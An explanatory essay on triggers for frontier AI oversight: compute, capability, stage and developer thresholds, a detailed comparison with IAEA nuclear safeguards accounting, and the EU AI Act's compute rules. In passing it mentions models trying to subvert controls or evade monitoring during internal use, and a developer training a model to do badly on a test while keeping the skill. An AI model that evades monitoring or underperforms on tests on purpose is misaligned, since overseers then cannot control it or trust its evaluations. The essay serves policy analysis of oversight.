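# Stage-based and threshold-based triggers for AI oversight

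## What an oversight trigger is and how a frontier model is built

An oversight trigger is a condition that puts an oversight duty into effect once a developer or a model meets it. The choice of trigger determines when outside scrutiny begins. A developer works on a large model for months before the public sees it, and a regulator or an independent assessor could step in before training starts, partway through training, when the company's own engineers begin to use the model, or only once it is on sale. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems (they write, code, answer questions and do much else) that are the best in existence or close to it.

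Until recently, developers brought in independent reviewers only in the last stages before a public release, according to RBC-Ukraine's news report *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* (November 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI arranged for earlier outside review of some of its own models. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will work inside the company and look at models during training and internal use. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

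### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has a condition, a time when somebody checks it, and a duty that follows if it holds. In OpenAI's proposal, the condition is a level on some shared measure of AI progress. The company suggested perplexity, among other measures, which is based on how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. The check happens before a developer builds a stronger system. The developer must then show that its safeguards are adequate and, most importantly at the first level, that it can reliably monitor what the model does.

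A rule can use a stage for one of these parts and a threshold for another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds on what a model can do, High and Critical. The stage determines when safeguards must be in place. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical while still under development, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

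The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, and models qualify mainly by passing a compute threshold. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations of these models at "appropriate trigger points" from early development onwards, then a full risk assessment before they go on the market. Here "trigger points" are the times when a model is checked, while the condition for oversight is the compute threshold it has already passed. A single condition can also combine a stage with a threshold. The monitoring rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) covers a particular kind of training, but only for models at or above a set capability.

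A rule needs to state when its condition will be checked, because the condition can be met weeks before anyone looks. A model might develop a dangerous capability halfway through training, but if the rule requires tests only before release, the duty starts at those tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that much of the risk could come from a few "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start the final large training run or whether to deploy. These decisions are natural times for a check. Developers can check some conditions earlier than others. They can estimate training compute before the run begins, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists.

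A trigger can impose a light duty, such as reporting to a registry of the kind Toner and Fist discuss in their summary of expert workshops held in 2023. A developer would tell the government how much compute a model needs, what data and architecture it uses, how it performs on tests and how the company manages risk. Koessler and colleagues list heavier duties, including extra evaluations with outside parties and notifying a regulator who may have the power to veto the next step.

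### From raw data to a model in use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose system into stages, from data collection to updates after release. The report notes that in practice the stages overlap and repeat, and that different companies sometimes carry out different ones. The boundaries below are therefore partly a convention, and a rule that depends on one of them has to define that boundary.

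**Data preparation.** Developers and data workers collect text, images and audio, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Some developers also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. No model exists yet, but an overseer could inspect the dataset, the filters, the records of where the data came from, and the plan for the training run, which sets out the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips.

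**Pre-training** is the first long training run. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The training software feeds it billions or trillions of examples and, when the model predicts wrongly, adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The run produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers also save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and have logs of how much computing the run used.

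In post-training, developers adapt the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good outputs. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automated check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program works. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

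An overseer could inspect more than a model's weights. METR, a research group that tests AI models, is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its access includes checkpoints, "rollouts" (records of what the model did in its attempts) and the records of the company's own monitors for misbehaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI may also show its assessors source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi points out that the engagements are short pilots with limits on which staff the assessors may talk to, so it is unclear how much of this they will see in practice.

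**Testing.** Testing continues throughout development, usually with a concentrated round before a decision to deploy. By then the developer has often combined the model with other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called scaffolding, and an evaluator has to decide whether to test the model alone or with this software. Testing produces scores, transcripts and reports. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds, and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. An internal group reviews both before deployment. OpenAI also publishes summaries of some outside evaluations in its system cards, the documents that accompany a release.

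In **internal deployment**, the developer's own staff use the model, perhaps to write code or run experiments. This may happen long before a release, or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats it as a separate phase between research and external deployment, and assigns it close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether the model does what its developers intend. An overseer could look at usage logs, the permissions that staff have given the model, and incident reports. The claims that the evaluation group Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI include the claim that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use, and records like these are the obvious place to check it.

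**External deployment.** People outside the company get access to the model, usually through an app or an interface that other firms' software can call. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can now test the model directly, and evidence about real use starts to build up, such as complaints, incidents and patterns of misuse. A developer can still withdraw a model if it has kept the weights on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights.

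**Later modification.** Other companies fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools, or use its outputs to train a different model (distillation). Bengio and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning on a larger model's outputs reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting its pre-training. Each change produces a new model or system, often held by a firm that had no part in the original training, and that firm has most of the evidence about what changed. The original developer also keeps changing its model through further fine-tuning and new databases, so a model under the same name may differ from the one that was tested.

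### Counting training compute

Of everything that pre-training produces, one number has become especially important in law: the total count of arithmetic operations in the run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. The standard rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six comes from what happens to each parameter as the model processes each token. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. To work out how to correct the parameters afterwards, it does about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six.

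Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That puts it above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, only those parameters count in the formula.

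Another way to count training compute is from the hardware, as Heim and Koessler (2024) do in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The hypothetical model would need some 190,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 such chips for nine and a half weeks. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and at 40 per cent of full speed the same run would take about 24 weeks. The two methods should give similar totals, and if they don't, one of the counts is incomplete.

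There is less agreement about what the total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. In the largest ordinary case they knew of, it took about 14 per cent, which would raise the hypothetical model's total only to 4.1 × 10^25. Those percentages date from 2024, and developers have since relied more on post-training for new capabilities. Heim and Koessler also consider it impractical to remeasure compute every time someone fine-tunes a model. By contrast, the recitals of the European law count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. Neither approach counts inference compute, which a finished model uses each time someone runs it.

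### Four kinds of trigger

A **stage-based trigger** fires when development reaches a defined step, regardless of the model's size or capabilities. For example, a rule might require a developer to file a safety report before its staff first use any new model. If the developer may not continue until somebody has approved the report, the rule is a stage gate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that companies produce structured safety documentation earlier in development, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI thinks this documentation should ideally be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step.

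In that proposal, "frontier" can mean models at the current cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, or any model above a fixed level of risk. Toner and Fist found that the two definitions diverge over time. Under either definition, someone has to measure something to know which training runs the rule covers. The stage of development therefore determines when the rule applies, but its coverage also depends on that measurement.

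A **compute threshold** is a threshold-based trigger that fires when training compute exceeds a set amount. Under the European rule, the hypothetical model above would qualify based on its training compute alone, before anyone had tested it.

A **capability threshold** fires when tests show that a model has a certain ability, or when the developer cannot show that the model lacks it. One example is OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach this level, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did. Astra was the first model the company placed at this level.

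A risk threshold is similar to a capability threshold, but it limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. American aviation rules, for instance, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set their capability thresholds.

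A **developer-based trigger** depends on facts about the company. For example, a law might cover every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would apply to all of that developer's models, including small ones, but not to a rival with a lower budget, however capable the rival's model. The workshops that Toner and Fist summarised also considered the money or energy that goes into a single model, and how many people use it. These are facts about a model, so the same company could have one model above the threshold and another below it.

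## How nuclear safeguards attach, and how far the model carries over to AI

People who design triggers for AI often start from nuclear safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections used to check whether civilian nuclear material ends up in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. This doesn't include uranium ore, though, because the agreements that put the treaty into effect begin full safeguards at a later step.

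### Where full safeguards begin

Uranium passes through several plants on its way to a reactor. A mill near the mine turns the ore into a concentrate, which a conversion plant purifies. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so an enrichment plant usually raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors, or to around 90 per cent for a weapon. A fabrication plant then makes the reactor fuel. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which also works in a bomb once a reprocessing plant has separated it.

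The rules come from the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 33 excludes material in mining and ore processing from safeguards. Under paragraph 34, a state that exports uranium or thorium at these early stages to a country without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination. A state that imports such material must report its quantity and composition. These reports are the only requirement at this stage, and neither is required if the material is for a specifically non-nuclear purpose.

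Full safeguards start when nuclear material pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. From then on, the state must keep accounts of the material, send regular reports and admit inspectors. The same duties apply when a state imports material at this stage or a later one, so it can't avoid safeguards by buying uranium that has already been purified.

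This condition combines a step (leaving the process stage) with a property (purity). Chemists can test a sample to determine whether a batch is pure enough. Safeguards can leave out the mines because uranium has to meet this condition before anyone can make a bomb from it or from the plutonium it yields in a reactor.

A state must describe a new plant to the IAEA before any nuclear material arrives. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, it must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors use the state's plans to choose where to measure the flow of material and where to put cameras and seals.

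A state can ask the agency to exempt small holdings from safeguards. Paragraph 36 covers particular uses, such as a few grams of plutonium in an instrument's sensor. Paragraph 37 allows exemptions by quantity, up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined (uranium counts for less than its full weight), ten tonnes of natural or slightly depleted uranium, and twenty tonnes of thorium. These limits apply to the whole country, so a state can't claim a separate kilogram for each laboratory. If it wants to store or process exempted material together with safeguarded material, the exempted material comes back under safeguards under paragraph 38.

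Under paragraphs 11 and 35, safeguards end when the IAEA determines that a reactor has consumed the material, or that nobody could practicably recover it or put it to any relevant nuclear use.

### How much is a bomb's worth

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Each form of material also has a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn it into finished metal bomb parts. The last column below gives the IAEA's targets for detecting that a significant quantity is missing, taken from an earlier edition of its glossary (IAEA, 2002).

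| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

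Highly enriched here means 20 per cent uranium-235 or more. The 75 kg in the bottom row is the weight of the uranium-235 alone. In reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, it would be mixed with about 1.8 tonnes of other uranium. The conversion times are for a state that has already built its workshops, practised on substitute metals and finished every non-nuclear part of the weapon. The IAEA accepts longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

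The IAEA (1985) acknowledged that physical and technical facts alone could not determine these figures, which also rested on "technico-political judgement and consensus". An expert advisory group had proposed values in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines. Critics think some of the figures are much too high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeats an earlier argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. The US Department of Energy has stated that 4 kg of plutonium could hypothetically be enough for one device, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress. The IAEA's figure is 8 kg partly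 because it allows for manufacturing losses, though the study notes that a state could recover much of the lost material. The 2022 glossary has the same table of significant quantities as the edition twenty years earlier.

Cochran accepts the shortest conversion time. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He finds the one-month detection target harder to understand, since a state could finish its bomb parts three weeks before the month is up. He also doubts that even a month's warning would leave time for diplomacy to stop the state, which would mean that a threshold based on a roughly correct estimate of the danger can still trigger too late.

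### Balancing the books

To find out whether material has gone missing, the operator divides a plant into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It measures the stock in an area at the start of a period, records each movement, then measures the stock again at the end. Inspectors check the records against one another and take measurements and samples of their own. The result is a single number, material unaccounted for:

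material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a fabrication plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. According to its books, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 594 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for, which is three-quarters of a significant quantity.

Whether that matters depends on the kind of plant. A reactor handles fuel in separate assemblies, which an inspector can count, so the difference should be zero and anything else needs an explanation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and no scale or chemical test is perfect. The IAEA lists the error to expect for each type of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The figure is 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent for plutonium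 fabrication, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, 4 per cent for a scrap store and 25 per cent for a waste store. The fabrication plant received 2,000 kg, so its expected error is 10 kg, which is enough to explain the missing 6 kg.

In a large plant these percentages become many bombs' worth. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Cochran puts the plutonium content of ordinary spent fuel at about 1 per cent, so the plant would separate some 8,000 kg of plutonium a year:

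1 per cent of 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

The 80 kg is one standard deviation, so the error will be larger than that, in either direction, about a third of the time. The IAEA has used planning figures of a 5 per cent false alarm rate and a 90 per cent detection probability. With those figures, if errors are normally distributed and the operator accounts for its material once a year, inspectors can treat a shortfall as suspicious only above about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A diversion would need to reach about 234 kg (132 + 1.28 × 80), or 29 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. A state that took 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a state that took nothing.

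The Office of Technology Assessment also used an 80 kg error as an illustration, but drew a less gloomy conclusion. A state that takes 80 kg can't know in advance whether the error will hide the theft or make the shortfall look like 160 kg, and the two are equally likely. Even a modest chance of discovery may deter a government that has a lot to lose. The Office nevertheless judged that conventional accounting could not give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of material a year at plants that process much more than about 100 tonnes of spent fuel.

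Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which close off some routes out of the plant, and design checks, which can reveal a hidden pipe. Operators can also balance the books daily or weekly instead of once a year. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, these methods make safeguards more effective than the accounting errors suggest, but it is very hard to tell by how much.

### A stage for the start, a quantity for the effort

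The IAEA has too few inspectors to watch everything with equal care. INFCIRC/153 asks it to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle where material could readily become a weapon, and to do as little as it can elsewhere. To compare different materials, the IAEA converts them into "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, and natural uranium counts for a ten-thousandth of its weight. Five effective kilograms could therefore be:

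- 5 kg of plutonium
- about 3.1 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent (3,125 × 0.04²)
- 50 tonnes of natural uranium

A plant with no more than this amount, in stock or in yearly throughput, gets at most one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, the agreement limits inspectors' time to a ceiling of 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is at least 450 inspector-days a year and rises with the amount of material. Within these limits, the IAEA also considers the material's physical form and how well the state keeps its own accounts.

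Nuclear safeguards start at a particular stage of processing, and how closely inspectors look then depends mainly on the quantity of material. This makes safeguards a partial precedent for both sides of the debate over AI triggers. If inspectors considered only the stage, they would examine a university's few kilograms of uranium as closely as the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and if they considered only quantity, they would have to cover ore, of which a country may have thousands of tonnes that are of no immediate use to a bomb-maker.

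Treating every state alike means spending heavily on states with large nuclear industries, even if few people suspect them of wanting a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment found that much of the safeguards budget went to three such states, Japan, Germany and Canada. The IAEA has since moved towards plans for individual states, in which it works out each country's plausible routes to a weapon and concentrates its effort on them.

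### Iraq and the reporting of earlier steps

Before 1991 the IAEA looked mostly where states told it to. In 1985 it acknowledged that although states had promised to declare all their nuclear material, the agreements contained no specific procedure for checking that the first declaration was complete. As the agency read its Statute, it could not search for secret activity. Its inspectors could do little more than check whether material was flowing between a declared plant and an undeclared one.

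Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had reported no violations there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to Iraq's declared research sites. Safeguards had missed the programme because Iraq had concealed the facilities, and starting safeguards at an earlier stage would not have exposed them if Iraq had concealed the earlier steps too.

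The Office of Technology Assessment found that the IAEA had long had the authority to request special inspections at undeclared sites but had hardly used it, mainly because member states would not support such intrusions. This finding is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's own account from 1985, and it suggests that the obstacle was at least as much political as legal.

In North Korea a year later, inspectors did find a problem by ordinary means, because their measurements did not match what the government had declared about its past plutonium production. They asked to visit an undeclared site, but North Korea refused. The IAEA could not compel entry and could only take the dispute to the Security Council.

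In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures needed no new legal authority, including environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. Cochran quotes the nuclear engineer Marvin Miller, who thought that sampling had dramatically improved the chances of catching illicit enrichment at a declared plant. The measures that needed states' agreement became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

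According to the IAEA, a state that accepts the protocol must provide information on its uranium mines and on the plants that concentrate uranium and thorium. It must also report stocks of material that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards, even if it plans to use them for non-nuclear purposes. After material leaves the safeguards system, the state must still report where it keeps much of the exempted material and how it uses it, and what happens to certain waste on which safeguards have ended.

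Under the protocol, full accounting still begins when purified material leaves the process stage that produced it, but the IAEA also gets a rough picture of the steps before and after that point. An inspector can therefore ask why a busy mine seems to supply so little uranium to the declared plants. In 1999 the agency used its wider powers to conclude, for the first time, that all the nuclear material in a particular country remained in peaceful use. The protocol applies only to states that accept it, so a government that wants to hide nuclear activity can decline.

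### The dispute over AI

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is common in research and policy. Scholars have used it to study the early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics often argue that the two technologies differ too much, but a failure like Iraq's is still a warning for any system that depends on declarations. For nuclear-style triggers to work for AI, its development needs a step that can serve as a starting point, and inspectors need something they can count once that step has passed.

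Defenders of the comparison point out that training a frontier model takes a large, costly installation that is hard to hide. The hypothetical model in the previous section needed 20,000 A100 chips for about 24 weeks. At up to 400 watts each, the chips would use about 8 megawatts, excluding cooling. Cochran quotes Miller's estimate that a secret centrifuge plant using less than 100 kilowatts and covering about 500 square metres could make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, close to one significant quantity. On power use alone, the training run should be much easier to find.

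Critics can reply that finding a building is easier than learning what it is used for. A hidden centrifuge hall has few innocent uses, and enriched uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces. An 8-megawatt data centre is ordinary, and its chips might train a model one month and serve a shopping website the next without leaving physical traces of either. A later section covers whether other technical methods could reveal what the chips have been doing.

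Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so the records should balance exactly. If a register lists 20,000 chips and an inspector counts 19,500, then 500 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. This part of the nuclear method carries over fairly well to a system that starts from hardware.

The accounting equation works for plutonium because whoever takes a kilogram leaves the stock a kilogram short. It fails for the model itself, which is a file that can be copied without removing the original. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 400-billion-parameter example would take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a thief copied them, the opening and closing stocks would each be one copy and the records would show no receipts or shipments, so nothing would be unaccounted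 for. Running a model also doesn't use it up the way a reactor uses up fuel, so it never drops out of the system on its own.

Defenders see this as a reason to attach oversight early, while the model is still on the machines that trained it, just as nuclear safeguards begin well before anyone holds a weapon. That answers the objection for a first large training run. It is less convincing for later models, because another firm can add to the first one, or train a new one on its outputs, with too little hardware to appear in any register of large clusters. Purified uranium can also be turned into enriched fuel and plutonium, but each of these needs another specialised plant, and inspectors can follow the material through. An AI equivalent of the starting point would cover the original model, but regulators could easily lose track of the models derived from it.

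The other main criticism is that inspectors can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Someone else may also make the model capable later by giving it better tools.

Nuclear inspectors can't prove absence either. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they can sometimes prove a violation beyond doubt, but never compliance. The IAEA described its work as testing hypotheses, and compared it to airport security, which has to treat every bag as if it might contain something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. Inspectors assume that a diversion might have happened, look for the signs it would leave, and grow more confident that none occurred as they find no such signs. An AI evaluator could reason the same way.

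I would call this reply half right.

The nuclear model shows that safeguards can be designed without demanding proof, which no inspection system can provide, but it does not supply the figures needed to apply the same approach to AI. The IAEA can work out what a 90 per cent chance of detection means in practice from the known errors of scales and chemical tests. Nobody has a comparable error figure for a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon, so it is hard to say how much confidence a clean result justifies. The lack of an agreed "significant quantity" for AI matters less, because the nuclear one began as a provisional guideline and experts still dispute it.

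Safeguards also cover less than most AI oversight does, because they check only whether nuclear material has left peaceful use. A badly run reactor can pass every inspection if all its fuel is accounted for. Much of the worry about AI concerns models that stay where they should be, such as one that evades its developer's monitoring during internal use, and perfect accounts of chips and weights would not reveal that. Nuclear power has separate safety regulators for what happens inside a plant, and AI could have them too. Safeguards are therefore a template for only part of AI oversight, and the rest needs tests of the models and records of what they did.

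States accepted nuclear safeguards as part of a bargain that gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI developer that already has chips and engineers gains nothing similar from letting inspectors in. This may not matter much within one country, because the government can require inspections, but it matters a great deal between countries, where inspections depend on agreement. Even the nuclear bargain allows a state to leave the treaty on 90 days' notice.

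The safeguards reform that followed Iraq may be the easiest part of the nuclear model to apply to AI. A trigger set at the start of training, or at 10^25 FLOP, does not catch a developer that never declares the run. Light reporting of earlier steps, such as large chip purchases and data centre construction, would give an overseer something to check declarations against, much as reports on mines do for the IAEA. These reports would not show what the chips had computed, but inspectors could use them to decide which buildings to ask about.

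## The case for compute thresholds

An overseer can learn from chip records who is able to train a large model. A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used for a particular model. The European Union uses one to select models for extra oversight, and some American state laws combine a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, with other tests. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for the method. They think compute is the best available way to find models that deserve a closer look, but a bad way to decide what to do about them.

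### A number that exists before the model does

A developer can calculate training compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens before training begins. It has its own reasons to get the figure right, because a large run costs millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training run itself, such as better protection against theft of the weights. Capability tests come too late to trigger such duties, and forecasters disagree widely about what the results will be. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

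Compute is cheap to measure and can be expressed as a single number. Capability testing, by contrast, is slow and expensive, and researchers have not agreed on what makes a good test.

Compute thresholds are harder to evade than thresholds based on test scores. With a given set of algorithms, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. With a test-based threshold, a company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying skill. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or model design. A later section discusses how far chips themselves can supply this evidence.

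Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, which they call optimistic, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Training the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model from the first section would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $25 million of chip time before salaries and failed experiments, and few university groups have that much money.

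Compute does not measure danger, and Heim and Koessler want it to serve only as a first filter. They argue that a crude measure should trigger inexpensive, reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, while costly or permanent duties should wait for a better measure. A developer might have to take some precautions as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but it could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency already uses a similar filter, carrying out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should ignore compute altogether, because small models, like large ones, can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants.

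Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a more political case. It appeared in autumn 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations and asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead. It argues that somebody still has to choose which models to evaluate. Without a filter, every new model would need a full set of dangerous-capability tests, which only the largest companies could afford, and most of those tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

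Transformer limits its argument to capabilities that no model has yet but that one may soon develop, such as real help with a bioweapon. It predicts that they will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator would set the threshold just above the compute used to train the current generation, test every model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests found none of these capabilities.

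That routine is sensible as long as the tests find nothing. It is less helpful once they find a dangerous capability, as OpenAI's tests did when the company placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The regulator then also has to worry about later and smaller models with the same capability. Transformer explicitly sets aside whether the compute threshold should be lowered at that point.

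### The European rule

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does so. The provider of such a model, meaning the company that puts it on the European market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

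How this works in practice depends heavily on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the rules, but the Commission enforces the rules and says it will follow the guidelines.

The guidelines use a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify. Neither does a speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute, because it can only transcribe speech.

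**What counts.** The general rule is that providers add up all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For synthetic training data that isn't public, this includes the compute behind data the developer throws away. Suppose the hypothetical model writes 5 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions, and its developer keeps the best trillion for further training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token:

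2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

All of it counts, which raises the model's total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25 before counting any compute for training on the new data. If a developer merges existing models into a new one, the compute that trained each of them also counts.

Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data, and training separate models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. Another exclusion, which is important, is training a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one.

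A developer's estimate of training compute has to be accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin makes no difference for a model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips before they start training, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the hypothetical run takes 24 weeks at a steady speed, it passes 10^25 FLOP in its seventh week. If providers only had to notify after the actual crossing, the Commission might not find out until the ninth week. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute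 for as long as the model is in development or use.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute. The provider has the burden of proof and should offer benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because reducing the risk is one of the duties that come with the classification. Those duties continue while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the provider's argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

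The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold to the class if it finds that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as much impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after the Act's scientific panel sends it a warning. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and reach, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one marker of reach. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee exemption, although somebody has to notice a dangerous model before the Commission can designate it.

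A company that changes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the hypothetical model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because processing the same extra data takes more compute on a bigger model. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold, as the Commission intends.

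The one-third rule produces some odd results. A company that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the hypothetical model would normally not count as its provider, but the Act would presume systemic risk if the company used the same amount to train a model of its own. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that knows less about the original model is therefore more likely to be covered. The guidelines call the one-third rule an indicative criterion, which gives the Commission some room in such cases.

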